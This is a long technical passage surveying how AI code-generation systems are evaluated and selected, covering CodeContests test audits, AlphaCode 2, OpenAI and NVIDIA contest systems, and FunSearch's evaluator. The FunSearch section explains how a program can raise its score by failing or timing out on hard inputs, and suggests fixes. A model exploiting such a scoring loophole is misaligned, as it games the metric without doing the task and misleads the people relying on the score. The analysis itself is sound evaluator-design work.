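This is partly because a mutated input can break the rules of the problem. *CodeContests+* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a problem that asks for an order in which to visit the points of a network, following its arrows. In a valid input, the arrows never form a loop. Changing one number can create a loop, and then no valid order exists.

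Requiring 30 solutions to agree should remove many such inputs, but not all of them. Suppose a problem specifies at least one item, and a mutation changes the number of items to zero. Thirty correct programs might all print 0, while another correct program crashes because its author relied on that minimum. The evaluator would then mark that program wrong.

Wang and colleagues used a language model to write a validator for each problem that checks whether an input obeys the problem's rules. Only 67.1% of the 1.18 million generated tests in CodeContests passed. They also ran human submissions to 10,166 problems on the dataset's tests. For more than 4,000 of these problems, the tests rejected at least 90% of the correct programs and at least 90% of the wrong ones. The researchers attribute this to invalid inputs and the lack of checkers.

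These inputs may also have affected AlphaCode's clustering. Li and colleagues trained the model that writes inputs for clustering partly on mutated tests. If many of those tests broke the rules, the model was trained on many bad examples.

Three papers by other groups have measured how often the CodeContests tests make each kind of error. *AutoCode* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) used 26 human submissions, half of them correct, for each of 7,538 problems. *CodeContests-O* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used about 11 million submissions but first removed those that could not run on the example tests and those labelled correct that failed them. *CodeHacker* (Shi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,000 problems. It first removed invalid test inputs, and it added checkers for the half of the problems that needed them.

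| Audit of the CodeContests tests | Correct programs rejected | Wrong programs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | 46.3% | 7.7% |
| Cai and colleagues | 14.8% | 18.5% |
| Shi and colleagues, problems that need no checker | 1.0% | 23.7% |
| Shi and colleagues, problems that need a checker | 15.3% | 22.3% |

The different preparations probably explain much of the disagreement. An invalid input can make any program crash or print nonsense, so it fails correct and wrong programs alike. Without those inputs, the tests rejected hardly any correct programs on problems that need no checker, but accepted nearly a quarter of the wrong ones. Some of the apparent strictness in the first row may therefore come from invalid tests that fail almost every program. Cai and colleagues also removed correct programs that gave a different valid answer to an example test, which would have lowered their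 count of wrongly rejected programs.

The percentages in the last column give the share of wrong programs that the tests accept, so they aren't comparable with the 4% from the hand check, which is the share of accepted programs that are wrong. The two can differ widely when most candidates are wrong. In the invented problem, 7,300 programs pass the examples, of which 300 are correct and 7,000 are wrong. If the hidden tests accepted all 300 correct programs and 7.7% of the wrong ones, 539 wrong programs would pass, making up nearly two-thirds of those accepted.

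These audits also covered different problems from the hand check. About 98% of the problems in CodeContests are training problems, with an average of 79 generated tests each. The validation problems average 190, and the researchers had removed any with too few tests. The tests behind AlphaCode's published solve rates may therefore be considerably better than those in the dataset as a whole, although they also reject some correct programs, such as the Python solutions that failed in the test set.

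Slow programs that pass the hidden tests raise AlphaCode's measured solve rates, while correct programs that fail lower them. No published audit shows which effect is larger.

### Stricter tests and their cost

Adding tests cannot let more wrong programs through, because a program must pass every test. But *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) notes that added tests can cause correct programs to fail. For one problem in that paper, generated tests caught 26 wrong programs but also rejected three that had previously been verified as correct.

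The same trade-off appears in CodeContests+, the dataset that Wang and colleagues built to replace the original tests. For each problem, a language model writes a generator for test inputs, a validator that checks those inputs, and a checker for the outputs. Rerunning the generator with different random seeds produces more tests. Cai and colleagues compared versions with about 25 and 97 tests per problem. The larger version accepted 10.7% of wrong programs, down from 14.0%, but rejected 16.2% of correct ones, up from 14.3%.

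Shi and colleagues had more success with tests aimed at particular mistakes. They gave an AI agent wrong programs that existing tests had accepted, and the agent studied each one and wrote inputs to make it fail. On problems that need no checker, adding these inputs to CodeContests+ cut the share of wrong programs accepted from 14.3% to 3.7%. The share of correct programs rejected stayed at about 4%.

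They also used the new tests to re-score programs written by recent language models. The strongest model's solve rate fell from 83.3% to 81.6%, and the weakest model's from 51.0% to 47.5%. Weak tests had inflated the weakest model's solve rate more, which fits the finding by Stroebl and colleagues that weaker models produce false positives at a higher rate.

*AetherCode* (2025), another set of contest problems, combined automatic test generation with curation by experts. Its tests accepted every correct program and rejected every wrong one in the collection of solutions used to check them. A system that writes a million programs per problem may still make mistakes that are not in that collection.

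## Contest systems after AlphaCode, 2023 to 2026

In its trial on the real judge, AlphaCode generated some correct programs that it didn't submit. A successor could improve by generating more correct programs or by choosing better which programs to submit. AlphaCode 2, announced by Google DeepMind in December 2023, tried to do both. Later systems gradually moved the testing from outside software into the model.

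### AlphaCode 2 adds a scoring model

AlphaCode 2 builds on Gemini Pro, one of Google's general-purpose language models. Google DeepMind trained several versions of it on contest problems and generated up to a million programs per problem, split evenly among the versions. As in AlphaCode, each prompt included random topic tags and a random difficulty rating. All the programs were in C++, because the team had found them better than the Python ones.

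AlphaCode 2 first removes programs that don't compile or that fail the example tests. This eliminates about 95% of programs and leaves an average of 50,000 per problem. About 7,300 in a million programs from AlphaCode's largest model had passed its filter, though on different problems. AlphaCode 2 then clusters the remaining programs by their outputs on generated inputs and keeps only the ten largest clusters.

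The last stage is a scoring model, another version of Gemini Pro trained to estimate, from 0 to 1, how likely a program is to be correct. It scores every program in the ten clusters, and AlphaCode 2 submits the highest-scoring one from each.

The scorer can help when the programs in a cluster differ in quality. In Backspace, the slow program that compares every letter of s with every letter of t may give the same outputs as a fast one on 50 short inputs, in which case clustering groups them together. A model given the code might detect the nested loops, or a mishandled special case that none of the inputs triggered.

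But the scorer doesn't affect which clusters AlphaCode 2 keeps. In the invented problem where one misreading produced twelve clusters of over 400 programs each, AlphaCode 2 would discard the cluster of 300 correct programs before the scorer ran. The scorer also can't recover a correct program that the example tests wrongly rejected.

Google DeepMind tested AlphaCode 2 on 77 problems from 12 Codeforces contests, with up to ten submissions per problem. AlphaCode 2 solved 43% (about 33 problems), and AlphaCode solved 25% (about 19). There is no published result for AlphaCode 2 without the scorer, so the scorer's share of the gain is unknown. The better base model must account for much of the gain, because AlphaCode 2 needed only about 100 programs per problem to match AlphaCode's result with a million. Only about five of those 100 programs pass the first gate, too few for clustering or scoring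 to matter.

### Wrong attempts and a thorough example test

Google DeepMind estimated that AlphaCode 2 would rank at the 85th percentile of contestants, compared with the 46th for AlphaCode. The estimate includes a simulated time penalty. A Codeforces user objected that the system needed up to ten attempts per problem to solve 43% of them, and that the points lost for wrong attempts should keep it from ranking so high.

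The effect seems to be smaller than that. On Codeforces, wrong attempts cost points only on problems the contestant eventually solves. An outside analyst found AlphaCode 2's accounts, counted the wrong attempts before each accepted program in 11 of the 12 contests, and arrived at a rating of about 1650, between the 85th and 90th percentiles. Speed helped the system, however. In one contest its result was worth a rating of 2196, while some contestants who solved the same problems had results worth as little as 1640.

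AlphaCode 2 also solved a problem rated 3200 for difficulty, which only 21 people had solved during the contest. Its developers said very few of the programs it wrote for this problem were correct. They suspected that it succeeded on its first submission because the public example test was unusually thorough, so an incorrect program was unlikely to pass.

Suppose 100 programs in a million are correct. If one wrong program in 10,000 passes the example tests, about 100 wrong programs remain alongside the 100 correct ones, and ten random picks will almost certainly include a correct one. If 5% of the wrong programs pass, about 50,000 remain, and ten random picks will include a correct one only about 2% of the time.

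A hard problem with thorough examples can be easier for this kind of system than an easy problem with weak ones. AlphaCode 2 never solved one problem rated only 1200, although it submitted many programs that had passed the problem's examples. Google DeepMind acknowledged that the system relied heavily on filtering out obviously bad programs. When people specified additional properties to filter by, it scored above the 90th percentile.

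### OpenAI's hand-built selection

In 2024, OpenAI entered a system called o1-ioi in the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a contest for school students. The IOI has six problems. Each problem is worth 100 points and is divided into subtasks with different limits on the input. Contestants may submit up to 50 programs per problem, see their subtask scores after each submission, and keep their best score on every subtask.

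The system used a reasoning model that OpenAI had trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. The system wrote 10,000 programs for each subtask and chose which to submit (OpenAI, 2025, *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models*).

The model wrote generators for random test inputs and validators that checked whether an input obeyed the subtask's rules. OpenAI kept an input only if at least 75% of the validators accepted it, a check that AlphaCode's clustering lacked. The system collected 256 inputs per subtask and clustered together programs that gave the same outputs on all of them.

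The system ranked the clusters by the average score of their programs. A program's score combined a learned estimate of its quality with penalties for errors on the generated inputs and for failing the example tests. Each submission from a cluster lowered that cluster's score, so the system became more likely to submit from other clusters. The researchers tuned the size of the penalties by simulating submissions on problems from earlier olympiads.

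The system also used the judge's verdicts. Once a program earned full marks on a subtask, the system treated its outputs on that subtask as correct. It then discarded candidates for any larger subtask that included the solved one if their outputs disagreed with those of the full-mark program.

In the live contest, o1-ioi scored 213 points, placing it at the 49th percentile. Fifty random submissions per problem would have averaged 156 points, while 10,000 submissions per problem, without selection, scored 362.14, just above the gold medal threshold. The selection procedure therefore added 57 points to the random score, while perfect selection could have added at least 206.

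OpenAI also tested the parts of the procedure on simulated Codeforces contests. The model alone had a rating of 1807. Rejecting programs that failed the example tests raised this to 2092, and the full procedure raised it to 2214, so the filter provided 285 of the 407 added points.

### A model that tests its own programs

OpenAI's next reasoning model, o3, does much of this testing while working on its answer. It runs its code on the example tests and revises the code if a test fails. When correctness is hard to check, it often writes a second, slow but simple program and compares the two programs' outputs on small random inputs.

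For Backspace, the simple program could try every way of typing s. A four-letter string has only 16, since each letter is either typed or replaced by backspace. If the main program only checked whether s ends with t, the comparison would quickly find a pair on which the two programs disagree, such as "abcd" and "ad". Unlike AlphaCode, o3 can then fix the mistake.

Self-checking is less likely to catch a misreading of the problem, because the same model writes both programs. If the model misread backspace as merely skipping a letter, both programs would look for the letters of t in order within s and would agree on every input. The example test would catch this mistake, so an outside test can still help even when the model tests its own work carefully.

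On the 2024 IOI problems, o3 scored 395.64 points with 50 submissions per problem, chosen from 1,024 programs. An earlier version had an estimated Codeforces rating of 2724, which would place it above 99.8% of competitors. OpenAI concluded that strategies o3 had learned in training replaced the hand-built clustering and selection. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of self-checking, because o3 was also trained with much more reinforcement learning than o1-ioi, and the version tested on the IOI problems had newer training data.

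OpenAI's o3 did not do all of its own selection either. For the IOI problems, OpenAI submitted the 50 programs on which the model had spent the most computation. For Codeforces, a learned scoring function ranked 1,162 programs per problem, and the system submitted up to ten.

In OpenAI's results for 102 Codeforces problems, submitting the ten programs that this ranking placed highest for each problem solved 73 problems. Ten random picks per problem would have solved about 62. For 79 problems, at least one of the 1,162 programs generated for each problem was correct. One problem had only six correct programs, so ten random picks would have had a 5% chance of including one, but the first program submitted was correct. The six problems that the ranking missed each had at most seven correct programs.

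### NVIDIA's tournament between clusters

NVIDIA used clustering again in GenCluster, its system for the 2025 IOI problems. The openly available model gpt-oss-120b wrote 5,000 programs for each subtask. As in o1-ioi, the model also wrote input generators and validators, and the system grouped programs that gave the same outputs on 100 valid inputs.

GenCluster then holds a tournament between the clusters. It represents each cluster by the program with the longest reasoning and matches it against ten randomly chosen opponents. In each match, the language model reads both programs and selects one as better. The system ranks the clusters by wins and submits programs from the highest-ranked ones, starting with each problem's last subtask, which is usually the hardest. AlphaCode 2 used its scorer to compare programs within a cluster, whereas GenCluster uses the language model's choices to determine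 which clusters to try first.

Samadi and colleagues compared several ways of choosing submissions from the same programs, with the usual limit of 50 per problem.

| Selection method | Score out of 600 |
|---|---|
| Longest reasoning, no clustering | 277.36 |
| Largest clusters first | 299.87 |
| Random, no clustering | 300.10 |
| Clusters with the most common outputs | 314.22 |
| Tournament, with a random program for each cluster | 406.49 |
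| Tournament, ranked by the judge's average score | 441.11 |
| Tournament, ranked by wins | 446.75 |

The tournament accounts for most of the improvement. Samadi and colleagues attribute the poor result for cluster size to the difficulty of the problems, which made correct programs too rare to form large clusters. The full method passed the gold medal threshold of 438.3, but by only 8.45 points and in a single run.

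Choosing the programs with the longest reasoning, much as OpenAI had done with o3, did worse here than choosing at random. Within each cluster, however, using the program with the longest reasoning as the representative helped. When the researchers chose representatives at random instead, the tournament's score fell by about 40 points. Long reasoning can be a sign of careful work or of confusion, so how well this rule works probably depends on the model and on which programs are being compared.

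Using more test inputs meant that fewer clusters mixed good and bad programs. But it also produced more and smaller clusters, which made the right one harder to find. For 35 of the 39 subtasks, the best program was in one of the top 50 clusters. That program might still not be submitted, because a problem's 50 submissions had to cover as many as 12 subtasks. The tournament used about 7.3 billion tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes), as many as writing all the programs.

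*Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding* (2026) describes a model trained to write better inputs for comparing programs. Given a problem and two candidate programs, the model runs both, analyzes their behavior, and writes a generator for valid inputs on which their outputs differ. The differing outputs don't show which program is correct.

### Using the judge's scores to write better programs

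NVIDIA's later method, GenCorrect, has the model revise its programs using the judge's scores. In *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026) run it for five rounds per problem. In each round, the model writes up to 200 programs and the system submits ten. The next prompt includes some earlier programs with their subtask scores and an instruction to improve on a subtask that still has points available.

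Selection within a round is crude. The system removes programs that don't compile, compares the text of the rest, and picks ten that differ from one another, without running any of them on test inputs.

Poor selection loses many points at first. On the 2025 IOI problems, NVIDIA's larger model averaged 343.9 points after one round of ten submissions per problem, whereas submitting 200 programs per problem would have scored 505. After five rounds, or 50 submissions per problem, the average was 502.0, so feedback recovered nearly all the lost points.

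The method gained less on the 2025 World Finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), where the judge reports only whether a program passes. The average number of problems solved rose from 9.0 to 9.6 out of 12 after two rounds and then stopped rising. Ficek and colleagues suggest that a pass-or-fail verdict gives the model too little information.

For the 2026 IOI, NVIDIA expanded the last round. The model wrote 1,000 programs per problem, and the system ran them on 100 generated inputs and ranked them with a scoring script that the model had also written. To generate and test many more programs, the researchers stored the model's parameters at lower precision and made other changes to speed it up. These changes made the model 3.7 times as fast but cut its single-program score on the 2025 problems from 59.4% to 52.8%.

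The system scored 535.4 points during the contest, ahead of the best human score of 498.27. It had the same limits on time, submissions and internet access as the contestants, but it used up to 760 NVIDIA processors, and the organisers did not supervise the run.

The expanded last round may have added little. Five later runs with the ordinary method scored between 495.0 and 545.8, with an average of 521.72. The live score was above that average but well within the range.

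### Contest results in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI had meanwhile moved away from hand-built selection. For the 2025 IOI it used an ensemble of general-purpose models and ranked behind only five of the 330 human contestants, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal level score* (2025). At the ICPC World Finals that September, its system solved all 12 problems, one more than the best human team. It solved 11 on the first submission and the hardest on the ninth. OpenAI's Mostafa Rohaninejad said that the reasoning system itself chose what to submit, with "no bespoke test-time harness whatsoever" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

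Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved ten of the same problems, which Google DeepMind (2025) said would have placed it second among the university teams.

In 2026, a contest system again used some software outside the model. At the AtCoder World Tour Finals, an OpenAI system solved all five problems of the algorithm contest and scored 8,300 points, compared with 4,300 for the best human. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI's Borys Minaiev, the system was a model with a small harness for using more computation during the contest. This is consistent with generating several answers in parallel and choosing among them, but doesn't establish that the system did so. The system still hadn't solved two of the problems after two hours and several attempts, but it solved both before the end.

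The clearest evidence that a leading model can do without an external cascade comes from Vals AI's *IOI* (2026), a benchmark run outside the contests. It gives each model the materials a contestant receives, including the example tests, and lets it write, run and test code in a sealed workspace. The model can't submit programs for scoring while it works, so it must decide for itself when its program is ready. The official tests then run once, on its one final program.

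As of November 2026, two models, Google's Gemini 4 Argon and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, had scored 100% on all 18 problems from three years of the IOI. Gemini 4 Argon averaged about 24 minutes per problem and GPT-6 Astra about 32. The 2026 problems came out after both models had finished training, so neither could have learned those answers beforehand.

NVIDIA's system, with its large batches of programs and 50 submissions per problem, had scored 89% of the available points on the 2026 problems. The systems compared differ in model as well as method, so their results don't show that self-testing is better than external selection for any one model. Specialised systems built on weaker models may still gain a great deal from an external cascade, as GenCluster did.

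Being able to run tests was not enough alone, either. With the same tools, Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 47.28% and Claude Sonnet 5 scored 45%. On 13 of the 18 problems, Claude Sonnet 5 used its entire response allowance on reasoning before writing any code to test, and the benchmark's software had to prompt it to continue.

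## FunSearch, 2023: validity checks, scores on every input and larger held-out cases

A contest program either solves its problem or doesn't, but FunSearch works on problems where some valid answers are better than others. In the cap set problem, for example, any set of points with no three in a line is valid, and a larger set is better. The evaluator therefore returns a score, and FunSearch searches for programs that score higher.

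In each round, FunSearch puts two stored programs in a prompt, lower score first, and the model writes the next version. Romera-Paredes and colleagues used Codey, a fast Google model for writing code, and did not train it further on their problems. The function it writes usually gives each possible choice a priority. The human-written part of the program, the skeleton, stays the same throughout a run.

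FunSearch keeps its programs on ten "islands" that evolve separately. Every four hours it clears the five islands whose best programs score lowest and restarts each one with the best program from a surviving island.

### The evaluator, step by step

In the pseudocode that Romera-Paredes and colleagues published, the evaluator does the following for every test input:

1. It runs the program in a sandbox, a closed environment that blocks internet access and limits memory. By default it stops the program after 30 seconds.
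2. It checks that the program ran without errors.
3. It checks that the new function doesn't call an earlier version of itself.
4. It checks that the program returned a score. An invalid solution produces an empty result instead.
5. If the program passes these checks, the evaluator records its score for that input.

After the last input, the evaluator sends the program to the database if it has recorded at least one score.

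This procedure runs every program on every input, whatever happened on the earlier ones, and stores any program that succeeds at least once. It has no gate between easy and hard inputs like the one AlphaEvolve later had. In the main text of their paper, Romera-Paredes and colleagues write that FunSearch discards programs that run out of time or produce invalid output, but the pseudocode discards only programs that fail on every input.

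The released Python code also trims the model's text before testing it if the text isn't valid Python. It cuts everything from the line with the error onwards and repeats this until the remainder is valid. If a model writes a complete function and then starts a second one that it doesn't finish, FunSearch keeps the complete function and tests it, whereas a strict syntax check would reject the whole text.

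FunSearch needs the rule about earlier versions because of how it builds its prompts. A prompt might contain priority_v0 and priority_v1 and ask for priority_v2. The model could write a function that calls priority_v1 and slightly corrects the result. But the evaluator puts only the new function into the skeleton, so the call would fail when the program reached it. The rule also catches such calls in parts of the function that the test inputs never reach.

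Checking for these calls requires only the program's text and takes almost no time, but the published procedure does it after the sandbox run and repeats it for each input. Checking first would have avoided every sandbox run for the programs the check rejects. Timeouts can waste more time. With 20 test inputs, a program stuck in an endless loop occupies an evaluator for ten minutes, whereas stopping at the first timeout would have ended the test after 30 seconds.

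This waste mattered little because FunSearch's tests were usually short. Romera-Paredes and colleagues estimate that repeating one of their experiments, with two million programs, would take 160 evaluators two days, or an average of about 14 seconds of evaluator time per program. The whole experiment, including the model's computation, would cost about $800 to $1,400. A cascade would save much less here than in a system where each evaluation takes hours.

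### A timeout on the largest input

FunSearch combines a program's scores on the different inputs into one overall search score. Romera-Paredes and colleagues give the mean as an example. The released code instead uses the score from the last input on which the program was scored.

Suppose a user wants large cap sets in six, seven and eight dimensions and lists the inputs in that order. Program A succeeds on all three. Program B builds larger sets than A in six and seven dimensions but runs out of time in eight.

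| Program | 6 dimensions | 7 dimensions | 8 dimensions | Mean | Last score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 210 | 440 | 250 | 440 |
| B | 112 | 220 | timed out | 166 | 220 |

FunSearch stores both programs. B ranks far below A by either method, so it will rarely appear in a prompt once the island contains programs like A. Its low score partly acts as a gate, but FunSearch assigns it only after running all the tests, so it saves no computation.

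The timeout lowers B's score only because sets tend to be larger in higher dimensions. In bin packing, where the aim is to fit items into as few bins as possible, a natural score is minus the number of bins. Suppose a program uses 42 bins for 100 items, 83 for 200 and 165 for 400. Its mean score is about −97 and its last score is −165. Timing out on the 400 items, the hardest test, would improve both scores, raising the mean to −62.5 and the last score to −83.

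A program can raise its score by failing on some inputs. A user can prevent this by giving each failed input a very low score or by requiring a score on every input. Romera-Paredes and colleagues trained their bin-packing heuristics on problems that all had the same number of items, so a failure could raise the score much less.

### Signatures

A program's signature is the list of its scores on the test inputs, so program A's signature is (100, 210, 440). Within each island, FunSearch groups programs with the same signature into a cluster. To fill a prompt, it picks clusters, favouring those with high overall scores, and then picks a program from each, favouring short ones. If a cluster has two programs and one is half as long as the other, the released code picks the shorter one about 62% of the time.

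AlphaCode used its behavioural clusters to choose submissions, starting with the largest. FunSearch uses clusters to keep its prompts varied, and selects among them without regard to size. A thousand slight variations of one program, all with the same scores, together have the same chance of selection as a single program with a different signature and an equal overall score. Programs in the same cluster may also behave differently, since two programs can build different sets of the same size.

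The probability of picking cluster i is proportional to exp(sᵢ/T), where sᵢ is its overall score and T is the temperature. A lower temperature favours the highest-scoring clusters more strongly. In the published code, T starts at 0.1 and falls towards zero as the island collects 30,000 programs, then returns to 0.1.

Even at a temperature of 0.1, a one-point lead makes a cluster e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as likely to be picked. When the scores are set sizes, FunSearch should therefore draw almost entirely from an island's top-scoring clusters. Signatures still add variety when several clusters tie. Under the last-score rule, for example, programs with signatures (100, 210, 440) and (104, 205, 440) have equal chances, though they may work quite differently. The separate islands add further variety.

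### Why a cap set needs no trust in the program

The points in the cap set problem have coordinates of 0, 1 or 2, and sums wrap around, so 3 counts as 0. Three different points lie on a line exactly when their sum is 0 in every coordinate. For example, (0, 2, 2, 1), (1, 2, 1, 2) and (2, 2, 0, 0) lie on a line. A cap set contains no three such points.

The skeleton starts with an empty set and considers the points in order of priority, adding each one unless it would complete a line. Every priority function that runs therefore produces a valid set, although a poor function produces a small one. *Generative Modeling for Mathematical Discovery* (Ellenberg, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, 2025) describes a new version of FunSearch for working mathematicians. It calls this kind of setup "hard-soft", because the model's function can be imprecise while fixed code strictly enforces the rules.

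FunSearch's best result was a cap set of 512 points in eight dimensions. The previous record was 496, according to Davis's (2024) review of the FunSearch paper, *Using a large language model to generate program mutations*. Anyone can check the new set from the published list of points. Any two points determine the third point on their line, so a short program can go through all 130,816 pairs and confirm that the third point is never in the set. This check works regardless of how the points were found or whether FunSearch's own evaluator had a bug.

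This check proves that a cap set of 512 points exists. It doesn't rule out a larger one, and mathematicians know the maximum only up to six dimensions. The same kind of check works for FunSearch's other constructions, such as a set of 754 points for an information theory problem where the previous best had 748.

Finding the 512-point set was much harder than checking it. Only four of 140 runs reached that size. At that rate, about 24 runs give an even chance of finding such a set, and just over 100 give a 95% chance. The other runs still produced valid but smaller sets.

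Ellenberg and colleagues tried the same problem with seven newer models, giving each eight short runs that cost between 50 cents and $20 apiece. The largest sets had 448 points, and only three of the 56 runs found one. The researchers note that the newer models might have seen the record-setting program in their training data, but if so, it didn't help them enough to match the record.

Longer runs didn't help either. With Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, two runs, each 50 times as long, found sets of 370 and 349 points, while the best of the eight short runs found 379. Ellenberg and colleagues recommend many short runs over a few long ones. They suggest that the model's earlier programs, which keep appearing in its prompts, may influence it too strongly.

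### People read the code and narrow the search

Mathematicians also want to know how fast the largest cap set grows with the number of dimensions. If the largest set in n dimensions has cₙ points, the growth rate, called the capacity, is the upper limit of cₙ^(1/n). Before FunSearch, mathematicians had shown that the capacity was between 2.2180 and 2.756.

One way to raise the lower bound is to find an admissible set, a collection of vectors that describes how to combine small cap sets into large ones. Each vector has n entries of 0, 1 or 2, exactly w of which are nonzero. No two vectors have their nonzero entries in exactly the same positions. For any three vectors, there is a position where their entries are 0, 1 and 2 in some order, or where exactly two are 0. A full-size set, written I(n, w), has one vector for every choice of w positions.

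FunSearch found a full-size I(12, 7), with 792 vectors, which raised the lower bound to 2.2184. The researchers then read the function that produced it. The function numbered the 12 positions from 0 to 11 and used only the remainder of each position's number after division by 4. It compared entries only within the four groups of positions that share a remainder: {0, 4, 8}, {1, 5, 9}, {2, 6, 10} and {3, 7, 11}. Rotating the three entries in any group left the priority unchanged.

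To make the pattern clearer, the researchers ran FunSearch again from this function with a slightly different score. They subtracted a millionth of a point for every excluded vector that had a higher priority than some vector in the set. They wanted a function that described the set more closely and relied less on the skeleton to skip bad choices. There are 531,441 vectors with 12 entries, so the total penalty was always less than one point, and FunSearch could never raise the score by giving up a vector from the set. The new function was longer but showed the groups more clearly.

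A symmetric priority function doesn't guarantee a symmetric set, because the skeleton may skip some vectors and keep their rotated versions. The researchers therefore checked the set directly and found that it was symmetric. They then rewrote the skeleton to build only symmetric sets.

With 15 positions, this restriction reduced the search from about 14.3 million vectors to 161,051 groups, because a symmetric set must include or exclude all rotated versions of a vector together. FunSearch found a full-size I(15, 10), with 3,003 vectors, and later a partial set with 24 positions, which raised the lower bound to 2.2202. The partial set has 237,984 of a full-size set's 346,104 vectors.

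Fewer than 1% of full-size I(12, 7) sets are symmetric, so restricting the search to symmetric sets could have ruled out all the good ones. But three of five unrestricted runs found a full-size set, and all three sets were symmetric. Romera-Paredes and colleagues attribute this to FunSearch's preference for short programs, which can describe symmetric sets more easily.

Davis calls this exchange between FunSearch and the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg, a member of the team, the most interesting part of the project. He gives Ellenberg "99.99%" of the credit for it, but notes that it depended on FunSearch producing human-readable code.

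### Which components the ablations tested

Romera-Paredes and colleagues tested the main parts of FunSearch on the search for a symmetric I(15, 10). They ran each version five times, with up to about 2.5 million programs per run.

| Version | Runs that found the full-size set |
|---|---|
| Full FunSearch | 2 of 5 |
| One earlier program in each prompt instead of two | 1 of 5 |
| One island instead of several | 0 of 5 |
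| No evolution: the same starting prompt every time | 0 of 5 |
| No priority function: the program writes out an ordered list of vectors | 0 of 5 |

The researchers call the skeleton and evolution particularly critical because the sets were much smaller on average without them. The counts in the table are too small to show this by themselves. With a single island, for example, FunSearch still found large sets, though never a full-size one.

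They also tried replacing the language model with StarCoder, an openly available model, and with random changes to the code. StarCoder found no full-size set in five runs but came fairly close. Random changes did much worse, and every run was still at least 240 vectors short after more than 50 million programs.

None of these experiments changed the evaluator, so they don't show whether a different time limit, other test inputs or a gate after the first input would have helped. The version without a priority function also kept the protection against invalid sets, because fixed code still went through the program's list and skipped any vector that broke the rules. The experiments therefore don't measure how much that protection contributed.

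Figures that Davis obtained from the FunSearch team show how useful a graded score was. In the best run, the starting function built a set 1,161 vectors short of full size. The best set was 468 short after 840 calls to the model, 75 short after 88,548 calls, and full size after 1,732,100. The first 5% of the calls closed about 94% of the gap. A pass-or-fail test for the full-size set would have rejected every earlier program, leaving FunSearch no basis for choosing among them.

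Romera-Paredes and colleagues write that FunSearch works best when a problem has a graded score, a fast evaluator and a skeleton with one separate part to improve. Davis suspects that FunSearch wouldn't work at all without these conditions, and that few mathematical problems meet all three.

### Davis's objections to the method

Davis also argues that FunSearch uses its language model in a strangely shallow way, because the prompts never identify the problem. This is slightly overstated, since a sample prompt in the released code begins by stating that the program finds large cap sets and also describes the function's purpose. But the prompt leaves out the skeleton and the evaluator, so it doesn't show the model how FunSearch will use or score the function. Romera-Paredes and colleagues themselves believe that the model makes little use of the problem's context.

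The model gets information about what works mainly from the earlier programs in its prompt. FunSearch selects those programs based on their scores, so an error in the evaluator would misdirect the whole search, and the model would be unlikely to detect it.

Davis also objects that the skeleton fixes every point's priority at the start and never updates it, which he calls the simplest possible approach. He suggests trying functions that depend on the set built so far, or more sophisticated search methods.

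Ellenberg and colleagues later tried several alternatives on a similar problem, which was to choose as many points as possible on a square grid so that no three form an isosceles triangle. A function that saw the current set and chose the next point did worse than fixed priorities. Starting with a full grid and removing points did even worse, and the functions evolved for this did worse on average than random removal.

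Requiring the set to be symmetric helped. On a 64 × 64 grid, the symmetric version found a set of 96 points, compared with 86 for the basic version, which also reached 96 with more computation. The best known set has 110. Davis was right that the choice of skeleton deserved more testing, but the more sophisticated function he had in mind did not improve the results here.

He also asks which other problems the team tried and whether they reported only the successes. The answer would affect how widely readers should expect FunSearch to work, but the 512-point set is valid however many other attempts failed.

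### Bin packing: train on small problems, select on larger ones

In online bin packing, each item must go into a bin before the next item arrives. All bins have the same capacity. First fit, a standard heuristic, uses the first bin with enough room. Best fit uses the fullest bin that can still hold the item. FunSearch started from best fit and evolved a function that gives each bin a priority.

Any packing that the skeleton produces is valid, but the heuristic also has to work on new items. To test this, Romera-Paredes and colleagues used three collections of problems:

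- a training set of 20 problems with 120 items each, which provided the search score
- a validation set of 20 problems with 250 items each, which they used to select the best heuristics
- four standard test sets, OR1 to OR4, of 20 problems each, with 120, 250, 500 and 1,000 items.

Item sizes were drawn uniformly from 20 to 100, and each bin held 150. This was the only step from smaller to larger cases in the published work, and it tested the results of the search, after the evaluator had scored every program on the training set.

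In a second experiment, the researchers drew item sizes from a Weibull distribution, a bell-like curve similar to the distribution of sizes in many real scheduling problems. The training and validation sets each had five problems with 5,000 items. The test sets had problems with 5,000, 10,000 and 100,000 items.

The table shows how many more bins each heuristic used than a lower bound on the number needed.

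| Test set | First fit | Best fit | FunSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR1, 120 items | 6.42% | 5.81% | 5.30% |
| OR2, 250 items | 6.45% | 6.06% | 4.19% |
| OR3, 500 items | 5.74% | 5.37% | 3.11% |
| OR4, 1,000 items | 5.23% | 4.94% | 2.47% |
| Weibull, 5,000 items | 4.23% | 3.98% | 0.68% |
| Weibull, 10,000 items | 4.20% | 3.90% | 0.32% |
| Weibull, 100,000 items | 4.00% | 3.79% | 0.03% |

On OR1, a problem needs about 48 bins, so the FunSearch heuristic saved only about one bin in every four problems compared with best fit. On OR4, it saved about ten bins out of 400 on each problem. With 100,000 Weibull items, the lower bound was roughly 40,000 bins. Best fit exceeded it by about 1,500 bins and the FunSearch heuristic by about 12.

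The Weibull result held across ten runs. The heuristics used an average of 0.44% more bins than the lower bound on the 10,000-item problems, with a spread of 0.11 percentage points. All ten beat both standard heuristics.

The researchers also excluded any heuristic that explicitly used the number of bins. A heuristic receives a list of all the bins, so it could count them and adapt its rule to problems with 5,000 items. Such a rule might score well in training and then fail on 10,000 items.

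### What a larger validation set can reveal

Sim, Renau and Hart (2025) show in *Beyond the Hype* that testing on larger problems can change which heuristic looks best. They tested a second heuristic that FunSearch had evolved on the same kind of training problems.

| Heuristic | OR1, 120 items | OR2, 250 items | OR3, 500 items | OR4, 1,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best fit | 5.81% | 6.06% | 5.37% | 4.94% |
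| FunSearch's main heuristic | 5.30% | 4.19% | 3.11% | 2.47% |
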